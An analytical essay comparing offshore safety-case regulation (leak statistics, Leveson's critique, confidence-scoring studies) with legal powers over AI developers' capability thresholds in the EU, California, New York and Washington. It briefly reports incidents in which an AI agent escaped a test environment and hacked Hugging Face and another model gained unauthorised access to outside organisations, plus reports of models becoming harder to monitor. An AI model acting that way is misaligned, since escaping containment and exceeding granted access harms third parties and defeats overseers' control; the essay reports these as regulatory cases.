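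A more basic problem is that the respondents had little to compare the regime with. To know that a safety case is the *most* effective method, they would need experience of other methods, and by 2019 Britain had not used its old offshore rules for a generation. They would also need to know how many disasters each method prevents, but disasters are so rare that an engineer could spend a whole career under a bad regime without seeing one.

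The survey still has some value. More operators disagreed than agreed that the 2015 rules had enhanced the regime, so they were not simply flattering the regulator. They can also report reliably on what they see every day, such as how long the documents are and whether specialists at HSE apply the same standard (two operators said they did not).

### Leaks and deaths

A large gas leak can lead to an explosion like the one on Piper Alpha, and leaks are frequent enough to count. HSE has kept records of offshore oil and gas releases since October 1992. Operators reported 241 in the year to March 2002, 29 fewer than the year before (WiredGov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2*, 2003). The more serious releases, which HSE classes as "major" or "significant", fell from 85 in 2009–10 to 73 the following year (Envirotech Online's *Threat to water quality from oil and gas leaks falls*)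 and 52 in 2011–12 (HRreview's *Oil and gas sector improves health and safety record*).

HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) covers the next ten years by calendar year. The last row of this table is calculated from the report's figures.

| | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded releases | 105 | 91 |
| Major releases | 8 | 1 |
| Significant releases | 39 | 15 |
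| Releases reportable under British injury and incident rules | 105 | 63 |
| All releases per million barrels of daily production | 67 | 67 |
| British-reportable releases per million barrels of daily production | 67 | 46 |

Major releases fell from eight to one, but the overall rate did not improve, so the figures can be used to praise or criticise the regime. Neither is a good measure of how well safety cases work.

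Changes in the reporting rules make the trend harder to interpret. HSE revised its list of reportable incidents in 2013, and from 2015 European rules added leaks to the count that operators did not have to report under British law. These made up 28 of the 91 releases in 2021. Without them, the rate falls by about 30 percent over the decade instead of staying flat. The fall in serious releases is also less certain than it looks, because the 2021 figures list 22 leaks of substances such as diesel and helicopter fuel separately, without a severity rating.

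Offshore hydrocarbon releases reportable under British rules fell 19 percent, from 63 in 2021 to 51 in 2022. Energy Voice reported a fall from 91 to 51, which would be 44 percent, but it compared the full count for 2021 with only the reportable releases for 2022. JPT's *Report shines light on offshore oil and gas health and safety* puts the full count for 2022 at 77.

Falling activity can also reduce accident counts even if nobody works more safely, because fewer wells and workers mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. Dividing by production is meant to correct for this, but it overcorrects on old fields. For example, a platform that produces 60,000 barrels a day and has six leaks a year has a rate of 100 leaks per million barrels of daily production. If the field declines and ten years later the same pipes carry 30,000 barrels a day and still leak six times a year, the rate doubles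 to 200, although the crew is in no more danger. Dividing by the amount of equipment in use would be fairer, and HSE's database has this information for 1992 to 2016.

The platforms have also aged. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* lists ageing infrastructure, declining reserves and cost-cutting as pressures on the industry. Old pipes would presumably leak more under any regime, so a flat leak rate on ageing platforms might even be an achievement. The statistics alone can't show whether safety cases offset the effects of ageing or make little difference to leaks.

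Recent counts of hydrocarbon releases vary widely from year to year. The trade association Offshore Energies UK (OEUK) publishes HSE's unvalidated counts, and its *Quarterly HCR Stats Q4 2023* (2024) recorded two major releases in 2022 and none in 2023. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) recorded 92 releases of all kinds in 2024 and 67 in 2025, none of them major. That fall of more than a quarter in one year is too sudden to credit to the regime, which hardly changed.

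Deaths are too few to show a clear trend. HSE counted eight in the ten years to 2014–15, when the industry had about 33,700 full-time-equivalent workers (Oil and Gas Advancement). It counted four in the ten years to 2021, when there were about 22,000. The two periods overlap, and a single accident with several victims would change the comparison. HSE's counts exclude deaths on helicopter flights to and from the platforms and on rigs in transit.

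The offshore industry can have serious safety weaknesses even in a year without deaths. In 2018 HSE warned the industry about "stagnating safety performance", according to HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025), although nobody had died on an installation the year before. In 2021, another year without a death, inspectors rated 26 percent of the topics they examined as poor or worse. The training company Astutis put the figure for 2024 at 30 percent, again with no deaths. Inspectors visit the more hazardous and worse-run installations more often, so these percentages probably make the industry look worse than it is.

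### Comparisons with Norway and the United States

It would help to compare Britain with countries that regulate offshore safety differently, such as Norway, which does not require an accepted safety case. OEUK's *HSE report 2023* (2023) states that Britain's rate of injuries causing lost working time is better than that of its North Sea neighbours, which include Norway. But most of these injuries come from things like falls and strained backs, so their rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. In the same report, OEUK called the number of releases "unacceptably high".

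The United States and Britain count offshore injuries differently. The US offshore safety regulator, BSEE, asks operators to report every injury that leads to time off, restricted work or a transfer to another job (*Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking*, 2025). HSE counts deaths, a list of specified serious injuries, and injuries that keep someone from their normal work for more than seven days. A sprained ankle that keeps a worker off for three days would appear in the American figures but not in the British ones, so comparing the published rates directly would make Britain look safer than it is.

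Norway's regulator, Havtil, publishes a yearly study of trends in risk level, such as its *RNNP 2024 summary report*. These reports help track one country over time, but a difference in risk between Norway and Britain could still come from platform age, weather or field type.

### How much a run without disasters proves

Safety cases are meant to prevent disasters, so their supporters cite the absence of disasters as evidence that they work. Zotov (2021) argues in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that the "previously recurring major accidents have ceased" in the North Sea since the safety case regime came in.

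The strength of this argument depends on how often disasters used to happen. If they occur at random, on average once every T years, the chance of having none in 33 years is

e^(−33/T)

If disasters happened once every ten years on average, the chance of 33 years without one would be about 4 percent, so such a run would be good evidence that something had changed. The chance rises to 27 percent with one disaster every 25 years, and to 52 percent with one every 50 years. These longer intervals seem more realistic for disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha, so Britain could quite easily have gone 33 years without one even if safety cases had achieved nothing.

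Even if the rate did fall, the safety case is only one possible cause, because other things also changed after Piper Alpha. Britain moved offshore safety to a new regulator and introduced separate rules on fire, explosion and well design, and companies had just seen how much a disaster could damage them. Luck also plays a part in whether a large leak becomes a disaster. HSE's head of offshore safety called the major gas release at the Elgin platform in March 2012 a "salutary reminder".

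### Leveson's critique

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She set out her objections in a November 2011 working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*.

Leveson's main concern is confirmation bias, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists first among the problems she identified. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to miss or explain away evidence that it isn't. Reviewers can develop the same bias. If they start from the operator's argument, they may check whether each step follows and never ask what the operator left out. Leveson also thinks safety cases can encourage what the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff write elaborate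 arguments instead of making the system safer. Her example is the Nimrod safety case.

She also argued that there have been few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work, and that some industries that adopted them, including offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates".

Peter Wilkinson, a former HSE offshore regulator who later led the development of Australia's offshore safety authority, wrote the most detailed reply. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he objected that Leveson gave no source for the claim about accident rates and that North Sea data did not support it. He was right to ask for a source, but the data he cited began only in the late 1990s, several years after the first safety cases, so they can't show whether accident rates rose or fell when the regime was introduced.

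Wilkinson accepted much of the rest. He agreed that rigorous evidence is lacking, but thought this unavoidable because major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented one. He added that detailed rules have the same weakness, since a regulator that writes them also assumes that whoever follows them will be safe. His best evidence was a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before preparing one. However, Vectra reviewed *perceived* benefits, so its evidence has much the same limits as the 2019 survey.

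Wilkinson responded to the concern about confirmation bias by arguing that the regulator must challenge the safety case rigorously. He thought Leveson had given this too little attention, and that British and Australian regulators were better qualified and better paid for the job than American ones had been. His answer is reasonable in principle, but it fits less well with HSE's own guide for inspectors, which did not call for extensive scrutiny.

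Other engineers doubted that confirmation bias was specific to safety cases. Ladkin, in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes* (2014), asked why the designated engineers who check aircraft designs in civil aviation did not suffer badly from it too. The 737 MAX has since weakened that argument, although Boeing's designated engineers also faced pressure from managers, so confirmation bias may have played little part. A contributor to another thread on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, observed that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment to both aviation authorities and safety-case regulators, and saw no systematic bias among the assessors.

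Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety engineers at the University of York, take a position between the two sides. They reject some of the criticisms as resting on false premises, such as that engineers always write the safety case at the end of a project. But they find the objection about confirmation bias credible, and agree that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases help. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of the bias.

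### When a convincing case is evidence of safety

Much of this disagreement comes down to how often an *unsafe* system could also get a convincing safety case. In terms of probability,

odds of safety after reading the case = odds before × P(convincing | safe) ÷ P(convincing | unsafe)

Take some invented figures. Suppose that 90 percent of the systems that reach a regulator are safe, which gives odds of 9 to 1. Skilled authors can write a convincing case for 95 percent of the safe systems, and for 80 percent of the unsafe ones. After reading a convincing case, the regulator should put the odds at

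9 × 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 10.7

The probability that the system is safe has risen only from 90 to 91 percent, so the regulator has learned almost nothing from hundreds of pages of argument. If reviewers probe hard enough that only 20 percent of unsafe systems still have a convincing case, the probability rises to about 98 percent.

Leveson in effect thinks the figure for unsafe systems is high, and Wilkinson thinks a good regulator makes it low. Squair (2014), replying to Leveson in the *NYTimes* thread, proposed lowering it by treating a safety case like a scientific hypothesis and challenging it with independent methods and evidence. He said he would have more faith in a document that argued why the system was *unsafe*. This seems a good suggestion. It would also work for an AI developer's claim that its model is below a capability threshold, if someone other than the developer wrote the opposing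 argument.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists among the standard criticisms of safety cases that they depend on the regulator's culture to be of any value. Two countries with the same safety-case law could therefore get quite different results.

### Tests of arguments and reviewers

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for errors of reasoning in real safety arguments. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, they combined what they found with fallacies from the general literature on logic to make a checklist for people who write and review safety cases. The taxonomy shows that some real safety arguments contain faulty reasoning, but not how common the errors are or how often one hides a dangerous fault.

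Others have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. The analyst scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into an overall confidence score for the claim that the system is safe. A regulator could then set a minimum overall score for acceptance. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA. Five used networks of conditional probabilities, six used theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. The researchers first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then altered the evidence to see whether the technique would give an implausible answer.

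They found counterexamples for nine of the 12. Two of the others lacked a worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the last was not suited to the test. A common problem was that strong evidence on some points could hide missing or contrary evidence on others. The result could also depend on how the analyst divided up the hazards.

A simple average shows both faults. Say that a system has five hazards. The analyst is 95 percent confident that the operator has controlled four of them, and has no evidence at all about the fifth. The average is

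(4 × 0.95 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.76

Now the analyst splits each of the first four into five smaller hazards, with the same confidence in each. There are 21 hazards, and the average is

(20 × 0.95 + 0) ÷ 21 ≈ 0.90

Confidence has risen by 14 percentage points without any new evidence, and the system still has a hazard that nobody has examined. A regulator with a pass mark of 0.85 would reject the system in the first form and accept it in the second.

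Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They acknowledged that a technique that fails on a counterexample might still do better on average than unaided judgement. But showing this would require controlled experiments or historical studies, and most of the techniques' inventors had offered only an example in which the technique gave a plausible answer.

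Graydon and Holloway found empirical support for just two of the techniques. For one of them, Nair and colleagues gave a presentation to 21 safety experts and then asked whether the technique would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway pointed out that people often give the answer they think a researcher wants, and that the experts had no data on whether the technique was accurate. The HSE survey has the same weakness, since it asked for opinions about effectiveness from people who had no way to measure it.

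The other study, by Cyra and Górski, is closer to an experiment on reviewers. They divided 31 master's students into three groups, each working on a different kind of argument step. Given the strength of the premises, the students rated the conclusion on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the same conclusions again. Their two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the kind of argument. The technique's answers differed from the students' by about the same amount, 0.7 to 1.1 points.

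That is a large inconsistency on a scale with only five points. If acceptance required a score of four, a reviewer could pass an argument one week and fail it the next. Professional assessors may well be more consistent than students, and there were only five examples of each kind of argument. Cyra and Górski used the students' answers both to set the technique's parameters and to test it, which could make it look more accurate than it is.

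None of these studies tested whether reviewers notice a dangerous fault. A better experiment would give the safety case for a system with a known fault to two randomly chosen groups of experienced assessors. One group would judge whether the argument was acceptable, as regulators usually do, and the other would try to show that the system was unsafe. If the second group found the fault much more often, that would be good evidence for Leveson's concern about reviewers, and it would give regulators an easy way to reduce the problem.

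## Legal powers over developer-chosen AI thresholds

As of early December 2026, an AI developer can release a model in the European Union or the United States without any regulator formally accepting its capability thresholds. The European Commission can question a threshold and, at least on paper, keep a model off the market. California can punish a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but not one that writes a weak framework. No US federal law covers thresholds, but in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

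### How the EU lets developers set their own tiers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It currently presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act is vague about how to meet these duties, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025).

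A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the EU AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

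The Code calls capability thresholds "systemic risk tiers". It makes them compulsory for four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under Measure 4.1 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer must define the tiers by what a model can do and make them measurable. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Otherwise, once a model had passed every tier, no further gain in capability would require its developer to do more.

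The developer must also apply a safety margin. In an invented example, a developer's biology test is scored out of 100, its second tier starts at 70, and a model scores 62. If the developer allows 5 points for ability the testers may have missed and 6 for possible later improvements, the total is 73, and it should treat the model as having reached the tier. If it allows 2 and 4 points instead, the total is 68 and the model stays below the tier. The Code lists such uncertainties but requires only that the margin be "appropriate". NRC staff and the nuclear industry argued for six years over a similar margin, for instruments whose errors they could measure.

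The developer then judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if it is. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. The Code calls the developer's judgement an "acceptance determination", which could confuse anyone used to offshore safety cases, where acceptance is the regulator's decision.

The Code requires developers to justify, in their frameworks, how their tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable, which is the kind of argument that Buhl and colleagues wanted in a safety case. But the Code gives no figure for acceptable risk, so a reviewer can't check the argument against a number like the FAA's one in a billion.

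### Changing a tier

Developers can change their tiers, so defining them in advance does less than CSET argued to stop developers from adjusting their tolerance for risk shortly before a release. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer updates its framework "as appropriate" and records how and why it did so. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

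A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but the Code does not specify whether this deadline covers updates. For example, a developer whose model scores 72 might raise its second tier from 70 to 75 on a Monday. If the deadline covers updates, the release has to wait two weeks, and the AI Office will have the new tier for at least one of those weeks. If the deadline does not cover updates, the developer could release the model on Tuesday and send in the new framework the following Monday.

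Either way, the developer doesn't need the AI Office's consent, whereas a British nuclear licensee needs ONR's consent to change an approved operating rule. The AI Office would still have grounds to object, because the Code requires the framework to remain at least "state-of-the-art". A developer that raised a tier just because its new model had crossed the old one would also struggle to justify the change in writing. Once a model is on the market, developers must review at least every 12 months whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it.

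### What the AI Office sees at release

The Model Report shows the AI Office how a developer applied its tiers, and is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable, what margins it used and what could make that justification fail. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, which lets the AI Office check some of the scoring itself. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter one in the meantime.

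A British offshore operator submits its safety case six months before production starts and waits for the regulator's answer, whereas the AI Office may not see the argument for a model's safety until the model is already in public use. The public may see very little, because developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only under limited conditions.

Following the Code does not prove that a developer has complied with the Act. CSET described signatories as gaining a "presumption of conformity", but the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission can therefore find that a developer with a properly written framework has failed to reduce a risk.

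### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information, such as the test results behind a claim that a model is below a tier. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can also appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*.

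The rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access can include everything the developer's own employees have, and more. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and can make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests. Before appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous year.

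These powers let the Commission check a developer's result without relying on the developer's tests, provided that it has people who can run good tests of their own. Christoph said that the unit responsible was small and that the supply of qualified outside evaluators was even smaller. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the unit to have 100 staff, although they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the systemic-risk rules.

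### What the Commission can order

Article 93 comes closest to a power of override. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission request that a developer:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU;
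- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the Commission has no express power to request that a developer bring a weak tier into line with that duty. It would have to evaluate the model and then request that the developer reduce the risk, or else restrict or recall the model, which it may do whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". It may therefore be legally simpler for the Commission to take a model off the market than to get one number in the framework changed.

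A "request" sounds mild, but ignoring one can be expensive. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Article 101 sets the same 3 percent ceiling for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives it as 1 percent. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaking the Act's substantive rules, which presumably include Article 55.

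A developer under scrutiny can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. This could turn part of a voluntary framework into something like a limit that ONR has approved. For example, a developer might promise not to release any model above its second biological tier until outside testers had checked the safeguards. If the Commission made that promise binding, the developer could no longer drop it by editing its framework.

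The Commission's fastest power, set out in the implementing regulation, is to order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. This low standard should make it less likely to demand proof of danger, as NRC staff in effect did at Davis-Besse. But the Commission would still have to identify a rule that the developer had broken, which is difficult if the complaint is that the developer chose a lenient threshold, because the Code let it choose.

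The interim power could also face a legal challenge. The regulation relies on two provisions of the Act that concern arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. A developer might well argue that rules of procedure cannot create a new power to block a model.

### How the Commission has used its powers since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

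Further requests concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission has also asked both companies how they have changed their risk assessments since the incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

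The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) described developers' duties and the new channels for complaints, but not the power to restrict or recall a model. In October Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. That phrase is broad enough to include a recall, but it is not an explicit threat of one.

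The Commission has so far only asked questions in both cases. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

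It is also unclear how far the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this. The dispute matters for thresholds because a model can do harm before its release, as these two did. The Code asks signatories to assess risks throughout development, but if the exemption covers testing, a developer whose model crossed its loss-of-control tier in the laboratory could break its promises under the Code without breaking the law.

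### California: following your own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

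That definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so a reviewer could not derive a threshold from it. No state body approves the thresholds. The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so a weaker threshold could apply for a month before outsiders know.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a developer fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk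 from their internal use of models. California's law therefore covers at least some of what happens before release, a stage at which the reach of the EU's law is disputed.

Making a framework binding without reviewing its content gives developers a reason to promise less, much as criminal liability does for British offshore operators. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models that both score 65 on the same test. One has promised not to release a model that scores above 60 without stronger safeguards, and the other has set its threshold at 90. If both release their models with no new safeguards, only the first has broken the law. Publication reduces this problem a little, because critics can compare the two frameworks and ask why one is so much more permissive. The fine is also small for a large company. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum for one violation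 would be $1 million in California, compared with $600 million under the EU's 3 percent rule.

### New York: the ban that lawmakers dropped

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model if this created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amendments removed that ban. A court could have used the "unreasonable risk" standard to override a developer's judgement, even if the developer had fully followed its own framework.

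The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will assess the developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could become a well-informed critic of weak thresholds, but a developer will not need its acceptance to release a model.

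### Washington: voluntary access and a forced withdrawal

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it imposed no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

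A developer deciding whether to take part can compare two costs. Let d be the number of days by which a government review would delay its release, and w the number of days a forced withdrawal would last. Each day of withdrawal costs k times as much as a day of delay, because customers already depend on the model. If q is the chance that refusing the review leads to a forced withdrawal, taking part is cheaper when

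d < q × k × w

Anthropic's withdrawal lasted 19 days. If a review took 10 days and k were 5 (both invented figures), a developer would lose less by taking part whenever q was above 10 ÷ (5 × 19), or about 11 percent. It could therefore treat the voluntary review as compulsory even if it thought a withdrawal unlikely.

Lawfare's conclusion therefore seems right about the incentives, although one forced withdrawal is weak evidence of how often officials would order another. The disclaimer still has some legal value, since a developer that declines to give access has not broken a licensing rule. But developers also lack some protections that usually come with licensing. Oklo, for example, received written reasons for the NRC's refusal and could demand a hearing. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework,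 so outsiders cannot tell what a model must do to pass.

Export controls are also a poor tool for reviewing thresholds. They serve national security and foreign policy, so officials can restrict a model without deciding whether its developer's threshold is sound. Officials could force a developer to withdraw a model that is below every threshold in its framework, or decline to restrict one that has crossed several.

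The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. According to Reuters (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor might find that a company has ignored its own threshold, as an offshore verifier might find a faulty fire pump, but a voluntary accord gives the government no legal power to change that threshold.

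### The four questions, law by law

| Law or arrangement | Who sets the threshold? | Must a regulator accept it? | Can a regulator question it? | Can a regulator override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer | No | Yes, by demanding information and testing the model | Partly: the Commission can request safeguards or restrict or recall the model, but has no express power to rewrite the threshold |
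| California, SB 53 | The developer | No | Only whether the developer followed its framework and described the risks truthfully | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The developer | No | A state office will assess developers and report on them | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | The developer | No | Only if the developer gives the government access | No |
| US export controls | The developer; export law does not deal with thresholds | No | Not as such | They can force a model's withdrawal, whatever the threshold |
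| White House Accord, September 2026 | The developer | No | Outside auditors may, depending on standards due in January 2027 | No |

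## The debate over whether the comparison with AI holds

People who have studied the question disagree about how much AI has in common with a reactor, an aircraft or an oil platform. The answer partly determines whether the law should make AI developers wait for a regulator to accept their capability thresholds.

### Adapting safety cases and risk criteria

Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety cases suit AI because the technology changes quickly. A rule that requires a particular test may soon be obsolete, whereas a safety case lets the developer use whatever evidence fits the system. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

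The simplest such argument is that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch a version in which the developer also allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once the model's abilities exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case. The argument fails for models that have dangerous abilities, and the authors admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably show that such models are safe.

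Koessler and colleagues argue for risk criteria. A company that sets each capability threshold separately might accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without realising it. A criterion puts both risks in the same units. It also commits the company to a limit in advance, so the company can't look at an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

Later proposals went further. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposed phasing in requirements. At first, developers would notify the government before a large training run. Later they would submit a safety case like those for nuclear plants, and eventually they would need approval both to train a model and to release it. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) also favoured approval, but listed steps governments should take first.

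### The York critique

Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has a research programme on them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this work uses the term "safety case" while neglecting the practice behind it. All three are at the University of York, and Habli was also one of the safety engineers who took a middle position on Leveson's criticisms.

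They argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to other industries that use them, and that this justification fails unless the researchers also adopt those industries' methods. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs after training and argue that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. The equivalent decisions for a model include what to leave out of its training data and whether to use a design whose reasoning people can't follow.

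They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template supports the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with test results alone, without explaining why those tests are enough. Another approach counts only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This leaves it unclear whether the case should include a fault that usually does minor harm but could occasionally do enormous harm, and who decides.

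The criticism is fair about where the effort has gone, though Buhl and colleagues mentioned that some safety cases begin before development. Timing also matters to a regulator, as it does with offshore designs. An AI regulator that first reads the safety case at release could hardly ask for different training data, since the developer would have to retrain the model.

Feakins and colleagues want to borrow more from other industries, including hazard logs, records of the risk that remains after each safeguard, and the ALARP principle. ALARP may not transfer as easily as they suggest. They note that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending humanity, the severity would seem infinite, and they think ALARP eases this problem. But under the offshore formula, an operator can reject a safeguard only if it costs several times the value of the deaths it would avert. If the severity were infinite,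 no safeguard would ever cost too much, so someone would still have to decide where to stop. Their example of a fuller safety case draws on published research, not on a developer's records. It shows what such a case would look like but not whether it would catch more faults.

### Letting the government set the tolerable risk

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes dividing the work for AI in the way Özcan found in other industries. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies, and a statistical test would then show whether a system meets it. The paper compares setting this rate to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will accept in return for getting around. An engineer can't derive the acceptable rate, and a developer that sets its own can pass a dangerous system by choosing a high one.

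Their test feeds a system many slightly altered inputs and estimates how often it fails, without access to its internals. On small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, where researchers could calculate the exact failure rate, the estimates were within 1 percent of it.

Strict limits are much harder to verify. Levy and Perl's worked example is a car's emergency braking system with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to work out how many samples a developer needs. To be 99 percent sure that an average failure rate is not more than one in a billion above the measured one, the number is

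n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images a second, that would take more than 70,000 years. A margin of one in 1,000 would require 2.3 million images. The method therefore looks practical for ordinary errors but not for catastrophic ones.

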